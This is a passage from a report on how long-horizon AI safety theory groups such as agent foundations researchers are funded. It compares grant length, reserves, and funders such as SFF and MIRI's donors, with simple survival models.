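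Even if HHMI did cause the improvement, longer appointments may not have been the main reason. Its scientists also received generous budgets, detailed feedback and prestige, and their laboratories may have attracted more adventurous students. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The difference in length was also fairly small. The main NIH grant lasts about five years and an HHMI appointment about seven, according to Nintil, a website that reviewed the same evidence.

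One NIH grantee's experience suggests that a grant's flexibility can matter as much as its length. In 1980, Mario Capecchi proposed three projects, and the reviewers advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application anyway, and the grant was flexible enough in practice for Capecchi to ignore the advice and put almost all the effort into the third project. This was a dangerous gamble because, under NIH's short grant cycle, the laboratory would have lost its funding without good results. Capecchi had strong evidence within four years and later shared a Nobel prize for the work.

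### Longer grants or larger ones

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 US professors about hypothetical grants. Each professor saw a grant of $100,000 to $2m, lasting two to ten years, and picked from a list of five the two most important changes it would make to their research.

Doubling a grant's length made professors about four percentage points less likely to choose to work faster, an option 36% chose on average. It increased risk-taking only among tenured professors. A larger grant made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to go in a new direction. All these effects were small, and changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% moved the answers by only one or two percentage points.

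Myers and Tham also estimated how much grant money professors would give up for more time. The average professor would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year, on grants averaging about $780,000. By their main estimate, a professor would value about $810,000 over six years as much as $1m over three.

Only 3.3% of the professors emailed completed the survey, although those who did resembled the others in funding and publications. Their answers also describe what they think they would do. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* argues the opposite, that a grant's length predicts its results at least as well as its size. But NIH's reviewers help decide the length, and they may give more time to projects they expect to succeed.

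The professors' preference for money is probably a poor guide to what small AI safety groups would prefer. Grants and similar outside funding covered only about $25,000 of the professors' average salary of $157,000, so most of them could keep working through an extra year without much more funding. In an independent group, the grant often pays everyone's salary, so stretching the same amount over an extra year would mean a pay cut.

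The finding about tenure is more relevant because staff at these groups don't have it. A four-year grant may not make them much bolder than a two-year one if they still expect to be looking for jobs when it ends. Longer support might have a larger effect if it amounted to job security, but there are few examples to study. Of about 222,000 grants to large US research universities between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% were the kind a small theory group would want, lasting more than six years and worth less than $1m.

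### Freedom to change direction

Scientists seem more enthusiastic about removing restrictions. The founders of Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients and published the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021). If they could spend their existing funding however they liked, 78% said they would change their research "a lot", 81% said it would become more ambitious, and 44% said they would test more hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

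These numbers are much larger than the effects Myers and Tham found, but they measure something different. The Fast Grants question was about control over existing money, with no limit on how large the change could be. The 81 respondents had recently received money from the people asking, and people can easily say they would be more ambitious with fewer rules. Still, the survey is a reason to try general support before assuming that a group needs a ten-year grant.

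Fast Grants raised more than $50m, made over 260 grants and decided the first ones within 48 hours. One grant went to a Yale team developing a saliva test. The team couldn't get money quickly enough from its own school, even though Yale had an endowment of more than $30bn. Of the recipients surveyed, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant. But the founders thought most recipients might have found money eventually, and guessed that the programme had brought some important work forward by about six months.

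The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that launched in 2021, funds scientists for eight years without tying the money to a project. The earliest of these terms can't end before 2029, so a full comparison with ordinary grants isn't possible yet.

### How much of a grant goes on applying for it

Researchers on short grants also have to apply for funding more often. In a survey by von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), cited by Carnehl and colleagues, astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on each application. Von Hippel and von Hippel estimate that success rates below about 20% are likely to drive at least half of active researchers away from US federal funding.

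Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain how applying can use up most of what a grant is worth. Applicants keep improving their proposals as long as the better chance of winning justifies the effort. If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, a winner has to write one so strong that the best rejected applicant would not have found it worth matching. Under the cost formula that Gross and Bergstrom use for illustration, and ignoring any benefit from writing the proposal,

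winner's effort = (value of best rejected project)² ÷ value of winner's project.

If a winning project is worth $100,000 and the best rejected project is worth $95,000, the winner spends about $90,000 worth of research time on the application. If the funder can afford more grants, so that the best rejected project is worth only $40,000, that falls to $16,000. These amounts come from an assumed formula, not data, and real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the reward for polishing an application. Still, it is plausible that competition wastes the most research time when many good projects compete for very few grants.

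Shortening the application form may not reduce the time researchers spend applying. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals.

AI safety funders face the same problem. If each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications took ten hours, applicants spent about three years of full-time work in total competing for $1m. At the astronomers' 116 hours per application, the total would have been about 35 years. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* describes how failed bids use up scarce senior staff time at small health organisations, which can rarely reuse the material they prepared. A shared application such as Lightcone Commons' should reduce this waste, since several funders can consider the same answers.

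Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and draw the winners from the rest. In their model, a lottery that 45% of applicants qualify for is as efficient as a contest that funds 45% of them, even if the lottery can fund only 15%. The average winning project is weaker, but applicants waste less time. Funders could also reward completed work or let staff look for promising researchers, much as regrantors do. Both methods risk favouring people who are already well known.

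Myers (2022) replied that the effort of applying can have value for society. Writing a proposal may improve an idea, and Gross and Bergstrom assume in their examples that this benefit makes up for a third of the effort. A theory group could well benefit from setting out its plan carefully every few years, but it is unlikely to learn much from rewriting the same plan for a fourth funder.

### The case for shorter grants

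A long grant can keep funding a researcher who was a poor choice. Carnehl and colleagues model a funder that doesn't know which researchers are likely to have good ideas in the future, though the researchers themselves do. The funder gives every new applicant one grant and renews only those who did the work. Researchers with poor prospects take the first grant and produce nothing, while the others work hard to get the next one. If the first grant lasted ten years, the funder would support both groups for that whole time.

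The potential savings are large. In a hypothetical example, a funder supports ten groups that each cost $300,000 a year, and three of them will eventually produce something valuable. The table shows what the funder spends over ten years if its review correctly identifies those three and it stops funding the other seven.

| Time of review | Total cost |
|---|---|
| After 2 years | $13.2m |
| After 5 years | $19.5m |
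| No review | $30m |

An early review saves the most money if reviewers can already identify the good groups. If they can't tell the groups apart after two years, a funder that renews three of them is choosing at random and will keep, on average, fewer than one of the three good ones. Waiting until the fifth year costs another $6.3m but could keep the other two. The case for short grants therefore depends on how soon reviewers can recognise good work, and good long-horizon research is the hardest to recognise early.

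Deadlines can help even when a funder is patient, because researchers with guaranteed money may put off the hardest part of a project. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model in which the funder can't verify an intermediate step of the project. In that model, the best arrangement is a flexible first deadline followed by a firm second one. For example, a theory group might report informally on its progress after three years, and the funder would decide whether to renew the grant after six.

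Slower work can also be a drawback. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors who were offered longer grants put less emphasis on speed, which might mean more careful research or only later results. A two-year delay matters more if advanced AI could arrive within the next few years.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Most of the scientists HHMI funded were already close to tenure, with their own laboratories and several important papers. Their success is decent evidence for giving long, flexible support to an alignment researcher with a similar record, but much weaker evidence for giving it to a newcomer with one promising idea. A small first grant followed by a longer one seems more sensible for the newcomer.

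Scientists who lost HHMI's support also still had their university posts, while an independent group that loses its main grant may have to dismiss everyone. AI safety funders could copy HHMI's two-year phase-down fairly cheaply. It would let researchers attempt something difficult without the risk of losing their income immediately, and the funder would not have to promise a decade of support.

AI also changes faster than biomedicine did in the 1990s. New models can make a five-year experimental plan obsolete in its first year, so a long grant for a fixed project could be worse than a short one. General support avoids this problem. A mathematical theory of learning may stay relevant for longer, but researchers developing one also need to be able to drop an approach that fails.

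The results would also be harder to measure. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* calls papers and citations very rough proxies for real progress, even in medicine. In alignment, an interpretability paper could attract hundreds of citations because it helps companies improve their products, while a proof that a popular safety technique can't work might save years of effort and get very few. An alignment version of the HHMI study would need experts to read and judge the work, and they would often disagree.

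A large funder could still run a useful trial. It could take applicants that its reviewers rated about equally, randomly give some two years of general support and others six, and ask outside experts to assess them all after eight years. With twenty or thirty groups, the trial would detect only a large difference. The funder would also have to keep the trial going even if the six-year groups had little to show in year three.

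## What long-horizon theory groups live on

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. One of its problems is how an agent should reason about a world that includes it and is therefore too big to model completely. Another is corrigibility, or how to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off even when this would stop it from reaching its goal. Progress on such problems is slow and few grantmakers can judge it, so the field is a hard test of whether philanthropy can support long-horizon research.

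### Who pays for agent foundations

In December 2024, Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed work that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI safety's largest funder, was not fully funding. The list included organisations below its funding bar, such as "most agent foundations work". Todd had just evaluated grants for SFF and was well informed, but he was describing another funder's decisions from outside. He thought Open Philanthropy could be wrong about some of these groups. He also guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. 80,000 Hours (2025) republished the article a month later.

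A regrantor who gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy told other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organisations.

Coefficient has since spent a lot on mathematics. In 2026 it gave $160m to Resolution, which grew partly out of Timaeus and its mathematical theory of learning, and $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Neither grant means that Coefficient would now fund a typical agent foundations group. Tsimerman's $10m is about 70 times what SFF recommended in 2025 for CORAL, a small group working on the learning theory of alignment, and a Fields Medal is much easier to assess than an unfinished theory. The *Opinionated Review* complains that Open Philanthropy relied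 too much on such visible signs of merit, and urges it to hire some of the very few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical content.

The clearer change is that Dustin Moskovitz's money now also reaches groups through SFF and Lightcone Commons, where Coefficient's staff don't make the decisions. Lightcone's evaluators include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have worked on agent foundations for many years. Todd's description probably still fits most of Coefficient's own grants, but it no longer describes all of Moskovitz's giving.

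Two small funders look specifically for theoretical work, according to Manifund. ILIAD takes applications at any time for research on the foundations of alignment, including from people outside universities, but doesn't publish its grant sizes. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, an average of $16,500. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. Prizes let the funder judge a finished theory, but they can't pay researchers' salaries while they develop it.

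### What SFF's 2025 round could buy

SFF has been a more dependable source of funding for these groups. Its 2025 round recommended $258,000, $230,000 and $202,000 for research led by John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. To help compare the round's recommendations, the table treats the average of these three, $230,000, as the cost of one researcher for one year, including overheads.

| Group | Recommended | Of which matching pledge | Researcher-years in full | Researcher-years without the pledge |
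|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $20,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), technical research | $165,000 | None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
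| CORAL | $140,000 | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's 1.0 is based on the $235,000 speculation grant it had already received from SFF, which replaced the smaller recommendation.

MIRI now does mostly communications and policy work, so little of its money would go to agent foundations. Without MIRI and the matching pledges, the round paid for about six researcher-years, or nine with Wentworth, Lorell and Payor. These figures are too high, because some of these groups also do other work. If each researcher cost $317,000 a year, as Forethought's staff do, instead of $230,000, the groups' six researcher-years would fall to four and a half. If researchers were willing to live on half of the $230,000, the same money could fund about twelve.

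Nearly all of this support came from a few evaluators. The three people in SFF's freedom track accounted for 82% of the money recommended for the groups in the table, and the fairness track recommended none. Two evaluators in the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI's chief executive and president, but that track directed only $46,000 to MIRI. Evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest so that the others can vote on whether to exclude them from a decision. A change of evaluators is a greater risk to the smaller groups than conflicts of interest are.

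### How MIRI lived without fundraisers

MIRI has dealt with this risk by keeping several years' costs in reserve. It started from modest sums. Its summer fundraiser in 2015, the biggest it had run until then, brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, as Soares reported at the time. The large gifts came later:

- Open Philanthropy gave about $7.7m in 2020.
- An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens in 2021 that MIRI sold for $15.6m.
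- Vitalik Buterin gave about $4.4m in cryptocurrency in May 2021.

The anonymous donor set an unusual condition that MIRI could spend at most $2.5m of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6m available in 2025 (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). This worked much like a five-year grant paid in advance. MIRI did not have to ask for a renewal, and because it had sold the tokens, a fall in their price could not reduce the gift.

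The three gifts totalled $27.7m, and MIRI spent between $5.4m and $7.7m a year from 2019 to 2024. The gifts let it go from 2019 to December 2025 without a fundraiser. MIRI (2024) expected to end that year with $16m, most of it in stocks and bonds, which had done well. By then it was living largely on savings. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* (2026) uses tax filings to put its 2024 income at $1.5m, and Longterm Wiki lists its expenses as $6.5m. A year later, its reserves were down to about $10m.

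MIRI's research changed completely over the same period. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017, separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed". According to MIRI's later strategy update, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The $15.6m gift arrived five months later. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 it began moving to communications and governance because its leaders had concluded that alignment research was going far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

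At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he then applied for grants and looked for jobs. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding.

Reserves therefore helped MIRI much more than they helped agent foundations. They let its leaders admit a failure and take two years to find a new direction, which is hard for a group that must report progress to get its next grant. But the agent foundations team lost its place at MIRI while the institute still had enough money for about two more years. An endowment would not have protected the team, since the same leaders would have controlled the money. A donor who wants a line of research to continue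 whatever happens to the institute needs to give the money to the researchers or write that purpose into the terms of the gift.

### The return to fundraising

MIRI aims to keep at least two years of costs in reserve so that it can hire with more confidence, start long projects, and spend less attention on fundraising (MIRI, 2025). It had spent about $7.1m in 2025 and expected to need $8m in 2026, so its reserve target was $16m. It had $10m and asked for the remaining $6m.

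MIRI's fundraiser raised $3.4m. About 350 donors gave $1.8m, and SFF matched $1.6m of it. MIRI described the whole $1.6m as conditional on matching, so its $215,000 speculation grant was apparently conditional too. By Christmas Eve donors had given $515,000, about a third of what MIRI needed to claim the full match. They gave another $1.29m in the last week of December, including $582,000 on the final day. MIRI therefore relied on late donations to secure a fifth of the next year's budget.

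Two large donations then improved MIRI's finances. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $2.9m from an anonymous donor, who offered it in January to complete the fundraiser's goal, and $10m from Moskovitz. MIRI says its reserves have roughly tripled. Adding all these sums to the expected $10m gives about $26m, enough for a little over three years at $8m a year.

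The 350 donors supplied only 11% of the $16.3m that MIRI raised in this period, while Moskovitz supplied 61%. Still, MIRI's donors have more varied sources of wealth than those of most safety groups. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have given at least $500,000, and five of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers. Their fortunes don't depend directly on AI companies, but MIRI thinks weak cryptocurrency markets may have reduced donations in late 2025.

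### Between a grant and an endowment

A reserve belongs to the group, as an endowment does, but it can be much smaller because the group expects to spend it and have donors refill it. MIRI would need a $200m endowment to fund an $8m annual budget at a 4% payout, compared with $16m for a two-year reserve. The model group, which costs $1.2m a year, would need $30m for an endowment or $1.2m for a one-year reserve. A donor with $30m could give one-year reserves to 25 such groups.

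Smaller organisations use the same approach. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing severe suffering, has a target of twelve months. It asked for $400,000 to expand in 2026 while staying at that level (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS), which is outside AI safety, was promised a sum between the two. LIMS's *Crypto tycoon commits £20m to another charity after recent large donation* reports that Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, committed £20m to the institute, whose director wants to build a permanent home for theorists. LIMS spent £2.26m in 2024 on an income of £907,000. As an endowment, £20m would provide about £800,000 a year, just over a third of that spending. If LIMS instead used the £20m to cover a gap as large as 2024's every year, the money would last nearly 15 years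 even without investment returns.

Donors may see a full reserve as a reason to give elsewhere. MIRI had planned a fundraiser in 2024 but cancelled it because it still had enough money for just over two years, and one of its staff agreed that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal. By the time a group's reserve looks low enough to attract donors, the group may have only a year to rebuild it. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk both publish their reserve targets, which at least shows donors that the money has a purpose.

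### The model group over ten years

How much difference does a reserve make? Suppose the model group starts a ten-year project under these assumptions:

- It costs $1.2m a year, and its grant covers everything.
- It already has its first grant.
- Each renewal has a 0.8 chance of success, whatever happened before.
- If it can't pay for the next year, it closes.

With yearly grants, a group needs nine renewals to last ten years. If each renewal has an 80% chance, the group has about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of winning all nine. On average, it would last only 4.5 years, which is too short for long-horizon research. With three-year grants, it needs renewals only after years three, six and nine, and its chance of lasting ten years rises to about 51% (0.8³).

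If the group has a one-year reserve and the grants stay yearly, it can live on the reserve after a failed renewal while it applies again. If the second application succeeds, the group receives the full $1.2m for that year, which refills the reserve. The group closes only if both applications fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It therefore has a 96% chance of surviving each renewal and a 69% chance (0.96⁹) of surviving all nine.

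The results depend heavily on the chance of renewal.

| Funding | Chance of lasting ten years if each application succeeds 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | 4% | 13% | 39% |
| Three-year grants | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| Yearly grants and a reserve that nobody refills | 20% | 44% | 77% |
| Yearly grants and a refillable reserve | 43% | 69% | 91% |
| Three-year grants and a refillable reserve | 75% | 88% | 97% |

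In the third row, the group can miss one year's grant but not two. A two-year reserve, MIRI's target, would let it miss two and raise its chance in the middle column from 44% to 74%. Refilling matters because a spent reserve offers no protection the next time.

The 0.8 figure is an assumption, though it falls between the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's renewal rates at its first and second reviews. Theory groups that lack the track record of the institute's scientists might be renewed less often.

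A funder might also be stricter about a three-year renewal, because it is committing three times as much money. But three-year grants remain better for the group as long as each renewal has more than a 51% chance, since winning three renewals at 51% is about as likely as winning nine annual renewals at 80%.

In reality, groups that have won one renewal are more likely to win another. Suppose half of all groups have a 95% chance of renewal each time and the other half have 65%. The average for new groups is still 80%, but 33% of them would last ten years on yearly grants, rather than the 13% expected if every group had an 80% chance. Nearly all the survivors would come from the stronger half. If funders can recognise the better groups, some of these closures are a sign that the funding system is working. In agent foundations, however, a group may have a 65% chance simply because its work is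 harder to explain.

### When the second application goes to the same donors

The 69% figure holds only if the outcome of a second application is independent of the first. The outcomes aren't independent if the group loses a Coefficient grant because Moskovitz has changed his mind, then applies to SFF and Lightcone Commons for more of his money.

Let *s* be the share of failed renewals whose cause also makes the second application fail. The chance of getting through one renewal is then

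0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) × 0.8.

| Share of failures with a common cause (*s*) | Chance per renewal | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 69% |
| A quarter | 0.92 | 47% |
| Half | 0.88 | 32% |
| All | 0.80 | 13% |

If half of the failures have a common cause, the reserve loses about two-thirds of its benefit. If all of them do, the reserve only delays closure by up to a year. Three-year grants hold up better because they give shared causes fewer chances to do damage. With both three-year grants and a reserve, the group would still survive the decade 68% of the time if half of the failures had a common cause.

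Funders whose wealth comes from different places can still turn down the same group for the same reason. They may share a low opinion of agent foundations, and some of the same people evaluate grants for several channels. A dispute with one funder can also spread to others. SFF withdrew its 2026 recommendation to Wentworth over public statements, not research, and other funders could read the same statements.

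An AI crash would be the most widely shared cause. One of Chen's contacts got an estimate from Claude of a 10% chance of a crash within two years. If that chance stayed constant and a crash ended all funding, a group otherwise certain to have its grants renewed would have only a 62% chance of lasting the decade. This is probably too gloomy, since few donors would stop giving altogether. Another of Chen's commenters wondered whether funding would matter much less after a crash. That might be true of urgent work on the newest models, but researchers with a half-finished theory would still need funding, and slower AI progress would give them more time to finish it.

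These figures strengthen the case for finding a donor beyond the usual funders. MIRI has had such donors from cryptocurrency, and a smaller group might find one in GTR or Astralis.

### The channels side by side

Fast grants are much too small to fund the model group by themselves. The median speculation grant in SFF's 2025 round would pay its costs for 12 days, and Manifund's median regrant would pay them for two days. Fast grants are far more useful to a single researcher, or to a group waiting for a larger payment. The table compares them with slower and larger sources.

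| Source | Speed | Size | Effort | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts through an Open Collective host | Depends on finding donors | No fixed size; Atlas Computing raised $2.1m in about two years | Finding donors, then filing a claim for each expense | The host can refuse expenses and, under Model A, has legal control | Until the balance runs out |
| Speculation grant | One week at best, with no promised deadline | Median $40,000 | One long form, which also covers the next S-Process round | One Speculator approves it, and the group keeps it even if evaluators disagree | One payment, with a possible top-up after the round |
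| Manifund regrant | Under a week if urgent | Median about $6,500 | A public proposal | One regrantor chooses, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and charitable | Often weeks or months, with no duty to renew |
| Multi-year foundation grant | From weeks to more than five months | Coefficient's largest run to tens of millions of dollars or more | Often getting a grantmaker's attention without an open call, then preparing for renewal | General support leaves spending to the group, but the funder decides on renewal | Usually two or three years |
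| Own endowment | Probably years to raise | $30m for a group that costs $1.2m a year | One very large fundraising effort, then managing investments | The group's board | Indefinite if returns keep up with costs |
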